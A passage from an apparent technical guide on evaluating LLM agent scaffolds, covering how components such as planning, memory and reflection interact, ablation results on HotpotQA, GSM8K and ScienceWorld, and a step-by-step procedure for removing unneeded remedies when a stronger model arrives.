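A scaffold usually combines several remedies, and two that help separately may not help together. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component except tools was only an instruction in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B answered multi-part questions from HotpotQA and was scored on how well its answers matched the correct ones. The table shows averages over ten runs.

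| Components | Score |
|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.233 |
| Tools and planning | 0.222 |
| Tools and structured reasoning | 0.215 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.193 |
| Tools, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.220 |
| All five | 0.177 |

The agent with all five components scored about a quarter lower than the one with only tools (*p* = 0.023). Structured reasoning alone lowered the score by 0.018 and reflection alone by 0.040. If these effects simply added up, the agent with both would have scored 0.175, but it scored 0.220. One can measure such an interaction as

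*I* = *S*(both) − *S*(first only) − *S*(second only) + *S*(neither)

which is 0.045 here. A value of zero would mean that the effects add up.

The combination of tools, structured reasoning and reflection scored highest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 43%. Adding memory lowered the score to 42%, and adding planning as well lowered it to 24%. On average across all combinations, planning lowered the score on both benchmarks.

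This is weak evidence against persistent plans. The planning component prompted the model to think about what information it still needed before each action, and no task allowed more than four steps. Tasks that short can't test whether storing a plan helps. The harm was also smaller with stronger models. On HotpotQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 with every combination that Liu tried.

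Some of the interactions are doubtful too, because most of the combinations ran only once. In one example, adding structured reasoning to tools, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254, but the agent with all four components averaged 0.170 over ten runs.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found interference in a more realistic setting, where agents had to recreate whole programs. With Qwen3.7-Max, adding file tools to a minimal scaffold raised the score by 4.57 points, and adding specialised helper agents raised it by 5.91. A task list gave a small gain and used 21% more input tokens. Shortening the history lowered the score by 4.86 points. The version with every component gained 7.37 points, less than the 10.48-point sum of the separate gains from file tools and helpers. The researchers did not report a version that left out only the harmful components,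 which might have scored higher.

Two remedies can also depend on each other. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that giving a 9-billion-parameter model a ledger alone left its score about the same as the bare model's. With both the ledger and a file of lessons, the score was 0.076 higher than the bare model's. Removing the lessons from the complete scaffold lowered the score by 0.049, and removing the ledger and the controls that depended on it lowered it by 0.088. Those losses sum to 0.137, nearly twice the gain from using both, so adding them would overstate the pair's contribution.

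When two remedies might interact, the tester should therefore run all four versions: neither, each alone, and both. Wang and colleagues did this with action checks and new advice cards on 32 household tasks, running each version twice. The checks alone raised completions from 21 to 31 in both runs. With the cards added, the agent completed 31 tasks in one run and 30 in the other, so the developers withdrew the cards. However, the checks alone had left only one task unfinished, so the cards might still have helped on harder tasks.

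### Removing memory and counting repetitions

Wang and colleagues also measured whether each component prevented the error it targeted, which is more informative to a tester than the success rate. They built a scaffold for the text game ScienceWorld with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then removed three components one at a time and ran each version on the same 241 tasks.

| Component removed | Error counted | Tasks with the error, complete scaffold | Tasks with the error, component removed |
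|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with task knowledge | Wrong fact or answer | 4 | 28 |
| Checks before actions | An action the checks would have blocked | 0 | 30 |
| Memory of the current attempt | At least three repeated observations whose results the agent already knew | 14 | 48 |

Without memory, the share of tasks with repeated observations rose from about 6% to 20%. Removing memory hid earlier observations and progress from the model, so this is fairly direct evidence that a record keeps an agent from repeating work. The researchers defined the errors before the test, so they are less likely to have picked a flattering measure. But each reduced version ran only once, and the results for the complete scaffold came from a separate batch of runs. The test also measured repeated observations, which are different from reversed decisions.

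The repetitions don't fully explain the lower scores either. When the researchers removed memory, some of the tasks that newly ended in a fatal mistake did not contain the error they were counting, whereas every such task did when they removed the cards or the checks.

The effects of these three components were nearly additive. Removing each one alone lowered the average score by 14.3 to 20.2 points. These drops sum to 49.3 points, and removing all three at once lowered the score by 47.5. Components that address separate errors may interfere with one another less than several instructions that all tell the model how to think.

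### Taking a remedy out when a new model arrives

A remedy that helped one model may be useless for the next. Developers quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) say that mechanisms they had built to compensate for a weaker model's faults became redundant, and one says they turned into "shackles". In Giampieri's test, a set of instructions developed with Claude Haiku 4.5 raised that model's success rate by 66.7 points but the stronger Claude Sonnet 5's by only 5.6, a gain that may be due to chance.

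Anthropic gives an account of simplifying its three-agent harness for building whole applications. The first version, built for Opus 4.5, already left out one part of an older harness. It no longer cleared the context and started a fresh agent from written notes, because Opus 4.5 had largely lost Sonnet 4.5's habit of wrapping up too early. An engineer at Anthropic then cut the new harness back drastically. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. After that, the engineer removed one part at a time and looked at the effect:

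- With Opus 4.6, the coding agent no longer had to work through the features in separate sprints. It worked coherently for over two hours without them.
- The planner stayed, because without it the coding agent built applications with fewer features.
- The evaluator now checked the work at the end instead of after every sprint. It had become unnecessary for tasks that the model handled reliably. On harder ones it still found gaps, such as a record button in a music program that didn't record anything.

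These were one engineer's judgements, and the account gives no success rates with and without each part. Anthropic likewise published no figures when it withdrew the task list from Claude Code for newer models. A more careful procedure would combine Anthropic's order of work with the tests described above:

1. List the remedies and the failure that each one should prevent.
2. Run the complete scaffold with the new model, including on tasks that start with a mistake.
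3. Remove one remedy and run the same tasks again, alternating with the complete version.
4. If the remedy had been active and its removal did no measurable harm, leave it out. If it was never active, the test says nothing about it, so put it back.
5. Test the next remedy without the ones already removed. If two remedies do the same job, each will seem unnecessary while the other is in place, and a tester who judged both against the complete scaffold would delete both.
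6. At the end, compare the reduced scaffold with the original one. Five removals that each lower success by one point may all go unnoticed, but together they lower it by five.

Giampieri's tool follows most of this procedure, running each task three times with each version. Its results showed that two of the four instructions developed with Haiku were no longer necessary for Sonnet 5. In a separate test, it wrongly kept an instruction that the agent had never opened, because two tasks happened to go worse without it.

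Removing a remedy that is needed is more dangerous than keeping one that isn't. If a tester removes a gate and sees no accident in 60 independent runs, accidents could still happen in up to about 5% of runs (a common rule of thumb is three divided by the number of runs). That risk may be acceptable when removing a reminder about the task list, but it is far too high when removing a gate that stops the agent from deleting a customer's only backup. Such a gate should stay unless something else prevents the deletion.
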